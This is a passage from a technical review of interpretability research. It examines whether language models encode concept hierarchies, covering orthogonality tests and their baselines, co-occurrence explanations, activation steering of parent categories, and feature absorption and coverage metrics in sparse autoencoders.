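But the estimates of Park and colleagues are closer to averages than to sums, and with averages the example works. The blegg vector is then $(a+b+c)/3$ and the lant vector is $a$, so

$$v_{\text{blegg}} \cdot v_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac13, \qquad \|v_{\text{blegg}}\|^2 = \tfrac{3}{9} = \tfrac13,$$

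and the blegg vector is orthogonal to "lant minus blegg". Parts (b) and (c) hold as well, because $a$ and $b$ have the same dot product with the blegg vector and a dot product of zero with the rube vector.

Any nested sets behave this way. If the set $P$ contains the set $C$ and all token vectors are orthonormal, only the tokens in $C$ contribute to the dot product of the two averages:

$$\text{mean}(P)\cdot\text{mean}(C) = \frac{|C|}{|P|\,|C|} = \frac{1}{|P|} = \|\text{mean}(P)\|^2.$$

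Part (a) follows from set inclusion alone. Part (d) does too, because the squared length of a refinement is $1/|C| - 1/|P|$ and these differences add up along a chain. Whitening also subtracts the average of all $k$ tokens, which lowers both the dot product and the squared length by $1/k$.

Real token vectors can't all be orthogonal, because Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors come close enough. Park and colleagues added an appendix showing that if token vectors are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the average of a set and the average of its subset approximately satisfy part (a) with high probability. This explains the result for untrained vectors, since the list of mammals is part of the list of animals in an untrained model too.

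None of this contradicts Theorem 8, because lant is subordinate to blegg by Park and colleagues' definition, even though both categories are meaningless. The blegg vector also steers perfectly, since adding it raises the logits of $a$, $b$ and $c$ equally and doesn't change those of $d$, $e$ and $f$. With as many dimensions as tokens, every set of tokens has such a vector. In Gemma, a vector has only 2,048 dimensions but must satisfy 256,000 conditions, one for each token, which is impossible for most sets. Since the right angles follow whenever the vectors exist, the informative question is whether meaningful categories have steering vectors when arbitrary sets of words don't.

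### Park's baselines

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the next version of the paper added several. Some replace the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. Others shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "animal" becomes a random set of vectors that still contains the set for "mammal". The test with separate 70 percent samples of each concept's words is another control, because some of the child's words are missing from the parent's list.

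| Vectors | Parent | Words used | Cosine of parent and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | true | all | close to 0 |
| Gemma | random | all | far from 0 |
| shuffled | true | all | close to 0 |
| Gemma | true | separate 70% | close to 0 |
| shuffled | true | separate 70% | about −0.2 |

Using random parents as a control addresses the objection about high dimension as the critics stated it. But the control is weak, because two unrelated vectors of similar length would almost certainly give a strongly negative cosine in this test.

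With full word lists, the right angles remain even after shuffling the vectors has made the categories meaningless. The near-zero cosines from full lists are therefore not evidence that Gemma learned a hierarchy, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* fairly calls the orthogonality "trivially true" for this version of the test.

The 70 percent test is the informative one. Why shuffled vectors fail it can be worked out with orthonormal tokens. Let $P'$ and $C'$ be the two samples. On average they share 49 percent of the child's words, which gives

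$$\text{mean}(P')\cdot\text{mean}(C') \approx \frac{0.49\,|C|}{0.7\,|P|\cdot 0.7\,|C|} = \frac{1}{|P|}, \qquad \|\text{mean}(P')\|^2 = \frac{1}{0.7\,|P|} \approx \frac{1.43}{|P|}.$$

The two no longer match, and the dot product with the refinement vector becomes negative. The cosine is about −0.16 if the child has a quarter of the parent's words and −0.24 if it has half, which agrees with the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found. This is a large deviation, since random cosines in this space are typically around 0.02.

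The cosines for Gemma's own vectors stay near zero because the words of a category share a component, so two different samples of animal words have nearly the same average. Set inclusion therefore can't be the whole explanation for Gemma. Park and colleagues found the same contrast for part (d), where the cosines also became negative for the shuffled vectors and stayed near zero for the real ones.

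A reader's experiment in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* fits this. The reader suspected that ChatGPT's nonsense lists might not be random enough, and drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The random categories again formed a regular shape, but they lay closer to the center than the animal categories. We would expect this if animal words share a component, because averaging largely cancels unrelated vectors but preserves what they have in common. In the same comments, the critics acknowledged that Park had sent them "much better random shuffling controls".

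The critics were also right that the polytopes, in which each category is a corner, are weak evidence of a learned hierarchy. Nonsense categories also form polytopes, as does almost any handful of points in 2,048 dimensions. Park replied that the theory makes a stronger prediction, that the tokens of each category gather at its corner. In Gemma they do, with some scatter.

### What part (a) cannot detect

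The baselines don't test whether the parent is a natural category. Imagine a parent called "bird or loan", made from equally many words for birds and for loans, and suppose the vectors of those two categories are equally long and at right angles. The parent's average is halfway between them, and

$$\frac{v_{\text{bird}}+v_{\text{loan}}}{2}\cdot\left(v_{\text{bird}}-\frac{v_{\text{bird}}+v_{\text{loan}}}{2}\right) = \frac{\|v_{\text{bird}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{loan}}\|^2}{4} = 0.$$

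Because bird words resemble each other and so do loan words, different samples would give nearly the same averages. The invented parent would pass the 70 percent test as well as "animal" does.

Some of the agreement also follows from averaging alone. If subcategories divide up all of a parent's words, the parent's average is the weighted average of theirs. The dot products in part (a) must then average to zero over the siblings, with the same weights, whatever the vectors are. Each subcategory's dot product still has to be tested for being close to zero by itself, so the unreported spread of the cosines matters more than their average.

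The similarity between sibling vectors is better evidence of a hierarchy than the orthogonality is. Shuffling removes this similarity even with full word lists, and set inclusion can't produce it, since neither sibling's list contains the other's. The similarity would also distinguish "animal" from "bird or loan", because birds and loans have nothing in common in the example.

### Word co-occurrence as the source

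Nava and Wyart explain the similarity of siblings without reference to steering or to any other use a model might make of its vectors. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur close together in text. "Tree", for example, occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They measure this for pairs of words in English Wikipedia with

$$M_{ij} = \frac{2\,(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j},$$

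where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ within 16 words of each other, with nearer pairs counting for more, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the single words. The measure is 0 if two words co-occur as often as chance would have it, 1 if they do so three times as often, and never more than 2.

To get unambiguous distances, they kept 11,735 words with one clear sense each and reduced WordNet to a tree by choosing one parent per concept. Average co-occurrence then falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between two words, following the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. The curve gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.05 for words three steps apart. These values mean that parents and children co-occur about 1.8 times as often as chance, and siblings about 1.2 times. Individual pairs vary around these averages.

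Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector by learning which words occur near it. The dot products of these vectors approximately reproduce $M$, so Nava and Wyart computed such vectors directly from $M$, with 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma.

Their theorem concerns a balanced tree in which every node above the lowest level has two branches. It assumes that $M_{ij}$ is positive, depends only on the number of steps between $i$ and $j$, and falls as that number grows. Exchanging the two branches below any node then leaves $M$ unchanged, so the eigenvectors of $M$, which are the main directions along which the word vectors are spread out, take only two forms. Some treat all words on the same level of the tree alike, and the rest contrast the two branches below a single node. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a direction that all words share. Among the contrasts, the leading eigenvalue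 for a node is at least as large as that for any node lower in the tree, so broad divisions come before fine ones.

The effect appears in a tree of seven words. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". An eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along a direction. With the fitted values, the eigenvalue is 3.47 for the shared direction, 2.71 for the direction separating plants from animals, and 1.80 each for the directions separating flower from tree and bird from fish. The plant-animal direction has a larger eigenvalue than the bird-fish direction because six words contribute to it instead of two, and words on the same side resemble each other.

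WordNet is not balanced, so Nava and Wyart sampled balanced trees of 15 words from it, up to 5,000 below each of 21 general words such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the leading $k$ eigenvectors of the actual word vectors with those the theory predicts. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and averages $k/15$ for a random subspace. Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors scored well above a baseline with shuffled labels. They also beat a stricter baseline that only shuffled the same 15 vectors within the tree, so the agreement depends on each word's place in the hierarchy and not just on the words being related. Smaller trees of seven words allowed 144 starting words, and most of them still scored above the stricter baseline.

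The results were similar with and without whitening, whereas the right angles disappear in Gemma without it. So the critics' explanation of the right angles, that whitening produces them, doesn't apply to the order from coarse to fine.

Nava and Wyart then repeated the test of part (a) without using a language model, on artificial vectors computed from the fitted curve and the WordNet distances. They used separate 70 percent samples, as Park and colleagues had. The cosines between parents and refinements clustered near zero, though with more spread than Gemma's, and random parents gave values well away from zero. Even without noise, the cosines between parents and refinements weren't exactly zero.

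Park and colleagues derived the right angles from the requirement that steering be clean, but these artificial vectors don't predict any words, so nothing made them meet that requirement. They were still built from a hierarchy, because the curve turns WordNet distances into dot products. The experiment therefore shows that a hierarchy in the statistics of text is enough to produce the near-orthogonality, but not that the pattern appears without any hierarchy.

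### Geometry and mechanism

Gemma's vectors could be arranged hierarchically without Gemma having a mechanism for hierarchy, such as a learned procedure that infers what is true of owls from what is true of birds. There is good evidence for the hierarchical arrangement for words at the output layer. Category vectors work for words that weren't used to estimate them, the right angles persist in the 70 percent test, siblings are similar, and the main directions run from coarse to fine. None of this is evidence of a mechanism for hierarchy, because word2vec's vectors are arranged in the same way and word2vec has no such procedure.

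Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence doesn't establish the second claim for Gemma. Their theory covers vectors computed from co-occurrence, and they call extending it to language model training an open challenge. Gemma's vectors fit the theory's prediction, but a model that had learned the taxonomy in order to reason with it might have similar vectors. Categories whose members seldom appear in the same texts could help distinguish these explanations. The vectors of such members should be less similar if the organization comes from co-occurrence, but should still share a component if the model learned the taxonomy.

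The origin of the arrangement also doesn't determine whether the model uses it. A language model could acquire an animal direction from word statistics and then rely on it in later computations, but only an intervention on the activations can show whether it does. Similarly, a general latent in an early block of a Matryoshka SAE may reduce the reconstruction error because animal words vary together along its direction, even if no later layer uses that direction.

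The co-occurrence theory fits the activations inside a model, on which researchers train SAEs, less well than it fits the unembedding vectors. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, single words such as "Animal" and "Cat" and took the activations from the middle layer. These activations agreed with the predicted order more than the baselines did, but much less than the unembedding vectors. Nava and Wyart tried only one layer per model and gave the words no surrounding sentence, and these choices may explain part of the drop.

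## Category information in the middle layers and its effect on answers

Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from middle layers, where results about unembedding vectors need not hold. Category information does seem to be present in these layers. Nava and Wyart report that Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), used linear transformations of activations to recover distances between concepts in WordNet. But a model may contain information that it doesn't use to answer questions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues tested both whether the activation for "Tokyo" is enough to tell that Tokyo is in Japan and whether changing the part of the activation that carries this information changes the model's answer.

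### A linear map from child to parent

Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, needs a prompt in which a child concept comes before its parent, as in "Tokyo is part of Japan". Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer, and $o$ the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in a later one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers chose layers 12 and 21. The model computes $o$ from $s$ and the rest of the prompt, and they approximate this computation by a linear map:

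$$o \approx W s + b.$$

$W$ is the average, over eight examples, of a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each coordinate of $o$ changes when each coordinate of $s$ changes slightly. $W$ therefore describes which parts of the child's activation influence the parent's, whereas a map fitted to pairs of activations could also pick up parts that merely correlate with the parent's.

Running the map backwards turns the activation for "Japan" into a direction among the child activations:

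$$\tilde v_{\text{Japan}} = \underset{n}{\text{mean}}\; W^{\dagger}(o_n - b),$$

where $n$ runs over examples whose parent is Japan. The researchers then scale the result to length one. $W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank inverse, which means that it ignores the dimensions that hardly affect the parent. Suppose activations had two coordinates and the layers in between doubled the first and shrank the second to a hundredth. An exact inverse would multiply the second by 100, so an error of 0.1 there would grow to 10. A low-rank inverse halves the first coordinate and drops the second. For Llama 3.1 8B it keeps 160 of 4,096 dimensions.

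The resulting direction marks places in Japan rather than Japan itself, so it may be the parent component that a child's vector should contain if additivity holds.

### Decoding and steering

Sakata and colleagues applied the method to two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their data covered locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics, and they fitted a separate map for each domain and level, 12 in all. They tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy that they hadn't used for fitting. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only the child-parent pairs that the model got right in a multiple-choice question, so the scores cover only knowledge the model had shown.

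Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. To measure steering success, the researchers change the activation $h$ at the child's last token in every layer, for example to move Paris from France to Germany:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}}).$$

With $\beta = 0.085$ for Llama 3.1 8B, the change is at most 17 percent of the activation's length in each layer. An edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France" as the answer. They compared the method with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the direction that best separates labelled groups, and with simply averaging the activations of each parent's children. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the domains, were:

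| Method | Accuracy | Steering success | Unrelated answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged child activations | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

For the last column, the researchers applied each edit to a child of a third parent, such as a city in neither France nor Germany, and counted how often the model's correct answer became wrong. The new method steers much better than the support vector machine and turns only slightly more of these correct answers wrong. The support vector machine also had an advantage, because its training data included part of the test set.

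Steering success is a lenient measure, since the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent was the model's top answer in 1 percent of cases before the edit and 31 percent after.

Two controls test simpler explanations. A decoder might recognize only that "Japan" is on the right level of the hierarchy, so the researchers gave each child a wrong parent from the same level and scored the decoder against these shuffled labels. Accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84, depending on the model, to 0.007–0.018. This drop adds little to the original scores, because a decoder that finds the true parent of 75 percent of the children can match a wrong label for at most the other 25 percent. The tests on unseen branches are better evidence that the maps generalize. In the second control, random directions of the same length had a steering success of 0.0014 on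 Llama 3.1 8B, so the edits don't work just by disturbing the activation. The support vector machine is a stricter comparison than random directions, because its directions also carry information about the parent.

### Information that is present but has little effect

Accuracy was fairly high for all four models, but steering success varied much more. On examples that all four models had answered correctly, the scores for two of the domains were:

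| Model | Organisms: accuracy | Organisms: steering | Research topics: accuracy | Research topics: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the decoder found the correct parent about as often in Qwen3 14B as in Qwen3 8B, but moving the activation along the same directions rarely changed the larger model's answer. Decoding only requires the information to be present at the child's last token, while steering also requires the rest of the model to use the information at that token, along that direction, and to have no other way of producing the old answer.

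Steering success also depends on which layers are edited. The main results come from edits to all layers at once. When Sakata and colleagues edited only layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, steering success was 0.40, compared with 0.04 for layers 12 to 21 and 0.002 for layers 21 to 30. They suggest that the information may already have moved before these later layers, possibly to later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on earlier ones. Switching off an SAE latent in a middle layer might therefore not change the answer, even if the latent accurately represents places in Japan and is active on "Tokyo".

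Part of the gap comes from the prompts in the main experiments, which listed several possible parents. When the prompts were plain sentences such as "Tokyo is part of", average steering success rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.47 to 0.72 for Qwen3 8B, while accuracy barely changed. A low score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model never uses a direction.

*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) found a similar gap between a model's own answers and the results of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. When given a plant's name and asked for its classification at each level, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every level right for 64 percent of plants. If errors at the five levels above the species were independent, this would correspond to about 92 percent correct at each. Linear probes on the deeper layers recovered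 the whole path almost perfectly, even when the input was only the plant's name. This is strong evidence of a learned hierarchy only if the probes were tested on species left out of their training, because a linear probe on thousands of dimensions can memorize much of a list of 4,271 plants. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 99 percent of paths right on a taxonomy of birds, so inconsistent answers are not typical of all language models.

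In Qwen2.5-7B, Tan and colleagues also found the right angles that Park and colleagues had predicted for the output layer, so this geometry doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, which compared seven language models with versions trained further on images. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal, and the similarities between their concept vectors at the output layer correlated at 0.95 or more. But six of the seven image-trained versions did better on questions about a described scene when a general word replaced a specific one, such as "animal" for "dog". Models with nearly the same arrangement of categories can therefore differ in how well they apply them.

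Interventions on SAE latents can leave the same uncertainty if researchers measure their effect on a probe. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to recognize how two words in a prompt are related, for example whether the second is more general than the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy at the best layer was 0.75 for more general words and 0.84 for more specific ones, and the information was spread broadly around the middle layers. Diera and Scherp then switched off the 256 latents with the largest weights in the probe. The probe's margin for "more specific" fell by 0.94 standard deviations, but its margin for "more general" fell by only 0.18. They conclude that the model represents the more general relation redundantly and the more specific one compactly.

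However, removing a linear probe's most heavily weighted inputs almost always changes its output, whether or not the model relies on them, so Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's own predictions. Their probes also didn't fully capture the direction of the relation. A probe that had learned the direction should do equally well when the two words are reversed and the labels swapped, but accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.07 for one relation and 0.24 for the other.

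### A separate subspace for each domain

In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions that affect answers depend more on the domain than on the level. A single map for all domains and levels would suffice if the model represented "belongs to this parent" in the same way for cities, athletes and mammals, but such a map reached an accuracy of only 0.66 and a steering success of 0.36. One map per level, shared across domains, did little better, at 0.69 and 0.38. One map per domain, shared across levels, reached 0.72 and 0.51, close to the full method's 0.75 and 0.56.

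Transferring a map from one domain to another showed the same pattern. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering success dropped sharply and was almost zero for some pairs of domains. The dimensions of the child's activation that the maps respond to most also overlapped less between domains than within them. Averaged over the domains, both measures on Llama 3.1 8B were highest when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 dimensions.

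Sakata and colleagues argue that these separate subspaces still have a similar internal layout. In two-dimensional plots, parent directions cluster by branch and spread out by level within each branch. To compare the layouts numerically, the researchers used persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the ball sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or disappear. Two sets of points count as similar if these changes happen at similar sizes. The average distance between two of the five domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a baseline of random vectors or nouns from ordinary text.

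The baselines weaken this result because the vectors for the five domains had been passed through the inverse map, averaged and scaled to length one, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the model's layer. These steps could make the domains resemble one another even without a shared hierarchical layout. A fairer baseline would put arbitrary groups of nouns through the same steps.

### Consistency across levels

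A decoder can find the right category at one level and the wrong one at another. For Leping, a city in China, the decoded chain was India, Eastern Asia, Asia. For "dolphin", it was Cetacea (the order of whales and dolphins), then fish. Neither chain is possible, because India isn't in Eastern Asia and cetaceans are mammals. These were the decoder's errors, since the test included only relations the model had answered correctly. Each level has its own map, and the method doesn't require the levels to agree.

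Testing whether the model itself keeps the levels consistent requires an intervention. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent of a concept and then asked about its higher ancestors. If the model keeps the levels consistent, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe, while moving it from Japan to China should change neither. In one successful case, they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model's preferred answer also changed from Western Asia to Northern Africa for its region and from Asia to Africa for its continent.

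For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should change all three levels changed the country in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent. When only the country should change, it changed in 42 percent of cases, and the region and continent each stayed correct in 85 percent. The 85 percent figure is less informative, because an edit that does nothing also preserves the region and continent. Averaging child activations, the weakest method for changing answers, preserved them slightly better. Over all domains, the top answer was the same before and after the edit in 86 percent of this model's failures.

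The continent changed more often than the country, which is surprising if the model works out the continent from the country. In at least 33 percent of cases, the edit moved a place to a new continent but not to the new country. Additivity offers an explanation. Suppose each country's direction is a continent component plus a refinement $r$. Leaving regions aside, the edit from Japan to France is then

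$$v_{\text{France}} - v_{\text{Japan}} = (v_{\text{Europe}} - v_{\text{Asia}}) + (r_{\text{France}} - r_{\text{Japan}}),$$

and the first bracket can change the continent without going through the country. In an edit from Japan to China the Asia components cancel, so the continent should stay the same. The equation is only approximate because the method scales all directions to length one, and the researchers leave the mechanism open. But the pattern fits a parent direction that contains its ancestors' components better than it fits step-by-step inference.

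The results for organisms depend strongly on the model. When both levels should change, the edits changed the direct parent in 84 percent of cases and the next ancestor in 98 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2 and 80 percent in Qwen3 14B. Each test covered only about 50 organisms, but the Qwen3 result shows that an edit can change the class a model assigns to an animal without changing the order.

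*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some further evidence for additivity. In an experiment on 26 animals, researchers looked for groups of SAE latents that affected Gemma 2 2B's answers about each animal's class, order and family. The group for the class was generally part of the group for the order, which was part of the group for the family. More specific answers thus involved the general latents and some additional ones. The evidence is preliminary, since the model made errors on the task, steering worked poorly, and the researchers left the experiment out of their main results.

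### A hierarchy of invented things

Real categories make it hard to tell where a hierarchy in the activations comes from. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight entities with made-up names and arranging them in a tree with two branches at each node. Entities on the same branch shared made-up properties. The researchers mixed sentences stating these properties into the continued training of existing models, without ever naming the categories. They clustered the entities' activations from layer 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and recovered the tree exactly. The same procedure did not recover the tree before this training.

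The model's predictions also matched the tree. The researchers taught the model an additional property for one entity only. The model then gave that property a higher probability for the entity's closest neighbor than it gave properties taught for more distant entities. This difference vanished when the researchers left the shared properties out of the training text. It was smaller in larger models trained on the same data, possibly because these memorize individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they showed only a correlation between the clusters and the predictions.

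The training text listed the entities together in random order, so close neighbors in the tree were not mentioned nearer to each other than distant ones. The frequent co-occurrence that Nava and Wyart measured for real words is therefore not necessary for a hierarchy to form in the activations, and shared properties are enough. Shared properties are still a pattern in the text, and learning them doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchy.

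### Parts, kinds and changing contexts

The five datasets of Sakata and colleagues link locations by "part of" and items in the other domains by "is a". A bird has every property that all animals share, but Tokyo doesn't have Japan's area or population and isn't a kind of Japan. The "is a" links also include individuals such as Lionel Messi, who is a soccer player but not a kind of soccer player. Of the 734 items in the editing test on Llama 3.1 8B, 361 were places and only 55 were organisms, the domain closest to the animal and bird example. The datasets also give every item a single parent, so experiments on them can't show how an activation represents someone who is both an athlete and an actor.

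Results from a few prompt formats also don't show whether a parent direction stays the same across texts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the activations of about 1,000 words after a neutral prompt with those after prompts about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes, at 25, 50 and 75 percent of each model's depth. Changing the prompt moved different words' activations in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variance.

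This matters for refinement vectors. If a new context adds a shift $\phi$ to each word's activation, the difference between "bird" and "animal" becomes

$$(x_{\text{bird}} - x_{\text{animal}}) + (\phi_{\text{bird}} - \phi_{\text{animal}}).$$

The refinement stays the same across contexts only if both words shift equally, and Hu and colleagues found that words generally don't. An SAE latent has the same decoder vector in every text, so a single refinement latent can capture only the stable part of the difference, and other latents have to account for the rest.

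## Whether a subcategory feature implies its category feature

"Owl implies bird" can be a claim about owls, about what the model represents, or about which latents are active together. Every owl is a bird, so one would expect the bird latent to be active on every text that activates the owl latent. Researchers therefore treat it as a defect when the bird latent is inactive on text about owls, and if one latent is active wherever another is, they treat it as the other's parent. Both conclusions can be wrong, because one of these claims can be true without the others.

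### Three meanings of "owl implies bird"

The claim about owls is a matter of logic. *Integrating domain knowledge* (2018), a paper on classifiers that use class hierarchies, expresses it through probabilities: a class has probability zero if none of its parents occurs. With a single parent, the probability that $x$ involves an owl is then

$$P(\text{owl}\mid x) = P(\text{bird}\mid x)\;P(\text{owl}\mid \text{bird},\,x),$$

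which is never greater than the probability of a bird.

The claim about the model is that a probe can read "bird" from the activation whenever the activation represents "owl". The claim about latents is that

$$P(\text{bird latent active}\mid \text{owl latent active})$$

is close to 1. Cao and colleagues call this share activation coverage.

Each of the three can hold without the others. Tinamous are birds, but a model that has seen the word "tinamou" only in lists of names may not represent them as birds, and its bird latent would then not activate on the word. A model may represent snow in almost every text about skiing, although people also ski on water, and the snow latent may still not activate because the skiing latent has absorbed it. The latent for times of day and weekdays mentioned earlier was active whenever the latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, although parties are not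 times and nothing suggests that the model represents them as times.

### First letters and silent latents

The best evidence that an implication can hold in the model but fail in the latents comes from first-letter experiments in 2024. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to name. They trained a probe for each letter on the model's activation at the new word, and compared each probe with the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to it. None of the SAEs they tested from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, identified first letters as well as the probes did.

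The probe recognized the S in "short", even though the "starts with S" latent was inactive on that word. The decoder vector of the "short" latent had only about a fifth of the S latent's similarity to the probe, but the "short" latent was about five times as strongly active. It therefore contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent does when active, which suggests that the model represented the letter no more weakly in "short". In the intervention described earlier, the model also relied on this contribution to name the letter.

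To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly even though none of the letter's main latents were active. They counted a word only if an intervention showed that one other latent, whose vector contained some of the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. This undercounts absorption because it misses words where several latents absorb the feature together or where the main latent is weakly active. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own for small Llama and Qwen models, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then attention has moved the letter information to the last token of the prompt. Sakata and colleagues suggested the same explanation for why edits to later layers rarely changed a place's country.

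First letters also give an example of the parent latents that faded and came back as Peng and colleagues enlarged their SAEs. For each size of SAE on one of Google's Gemini embedding models, they found the best latent for words starting with "a". The table shows the share of words that activated this latent, grouped by their first two letters.

| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
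| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The SAE with 2,048 latents had separate latents for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and the "a" latent was mostly inactive on those words. The decoder vectors of the three specific latents each contained a sizeable component of the "a" direction, as absorption predicts. In the largest SAE, the specific latents did not contain this component, and the "a" latent was again active on nearly all the words.

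The gap also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per text as the largest ones, which suggests that the limit on active latents caused the gap. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem. But they studied the inner layers of language models instead of text embeddings, and their widest Gemma SAEs had about 65,000 latents, half as many as Peng and colleagues' largest. It is still unknown whether parent latents also return in language models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing this next.

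### What an SAE saves by silencing a parent

The general latent's silence lowers the total strength of the latents, as the earlier calculation showed, and also the number of active ones. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for US cities that is silent on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents. Suppose that ten of 1,000 tokens name US cities, four of them New York and one Detroit. If the general latent is active on all ten, the three latents are active 15 times in total. If it is silent on New York and Detroit, they are active only ten times, and with full absorption the reconstruction is just as good. An SAE that penalizes active latents avoids the penalty on five activations. An SAE with a fixed limit on active latents can use those five activations for other latents that reduce its error.

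One might ask why the SAE doesn't save a latent by silencing the specific one instead. A calculation adapted from *HiPACE* gives the answer. Let the parent's vector have length one and the refinement vector length $\alpha$, and let each active latent cost $\lambda$. A text about one bird then has these costs:

- a bird latent with the full vector, parent plus refinement: $\lambda$
- an animal latent and a refinement latent: $2\lambda$
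- an animal latent alone: $\lambda + \alpha^2$, because the refinement is missing from the reconstruction

The full bird latent is cheapest at any $\lambda$ above zero. The comparison changes if a text involves $k$ different children at once, for example owls, gulls and hens. Full latents for all of them cost $k\lambda$, while the animal latent alone costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$, which is less if

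$$\lambda > \frac{k}{k-1}\,\alpha^2.$$

A strong penalty can therefore preserve the general latent and eliminate the specific ones. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although it is the reverse of what happened to "short". It doesn't break the implication between latents, because no child latent remains to test.

Silence is not the most economical description by every measure. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare how many bits it takes to record which latents are active. Let $H(p)$ be the average number of bits needed to record whether an event of probability $p$ has happened, and suppose again that 25 percent of inputs involve animals and 5 percent birds. An SAE with absorption has a latent for birds and one for all other animals, and recording each separately takes

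$$H(0.20) + H(0.05) \approx 1.008 \text{ bits}.$$

One can instead record whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird:

$$H(0.25) + 0.25\,H(0.20) \approx 0.992 \text{ bits}.$$

The second code is shorter for any such hierarchy, even though it has more active latents on average. So the incentive to keep the category latent inactive when a subcategory latent is active comes from penalizing the number of active latents. A training objective that measured description length could favor the hierarchy instead.

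### High coverage without a shared meaning

Drawing the converse conclusion, that a latent with high coverage of another is its parent, first requires comparing that coverage with chance. If two latents are active independently, coverage equals the share of all tokens on which the supposed parent is active. A latent active on 95 percent of tokens therefore covers almost any other latent at about 0.95. The extreme case is the constant that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. *Feature Hedging* treats this constant as a feature that is always on, which makes it a parent of every other feature by definition.

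Dividing coverage by the parent's base rate corrects for this:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{parent active}\mid\text{child active})}{P(\text{parent active})}.$$

A latent active on 95 percent of tokens can't have a lift above 1.05, while one active on 1 percent of tokens that covers another latent at 0.95 has a lift of 95.

A high lift shows that two latents are associated, but not that one concept is a kind of the other. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) linked latents in different layers of two small Pythia models. They required a lift above 2 and kept only links that reappeared in at least 80 percent of random resamples of the tokens. Still, 99.6 percent of the links in their main network connected latents whose contexts overlapped without the tokens of one being strictly included in those of the other.

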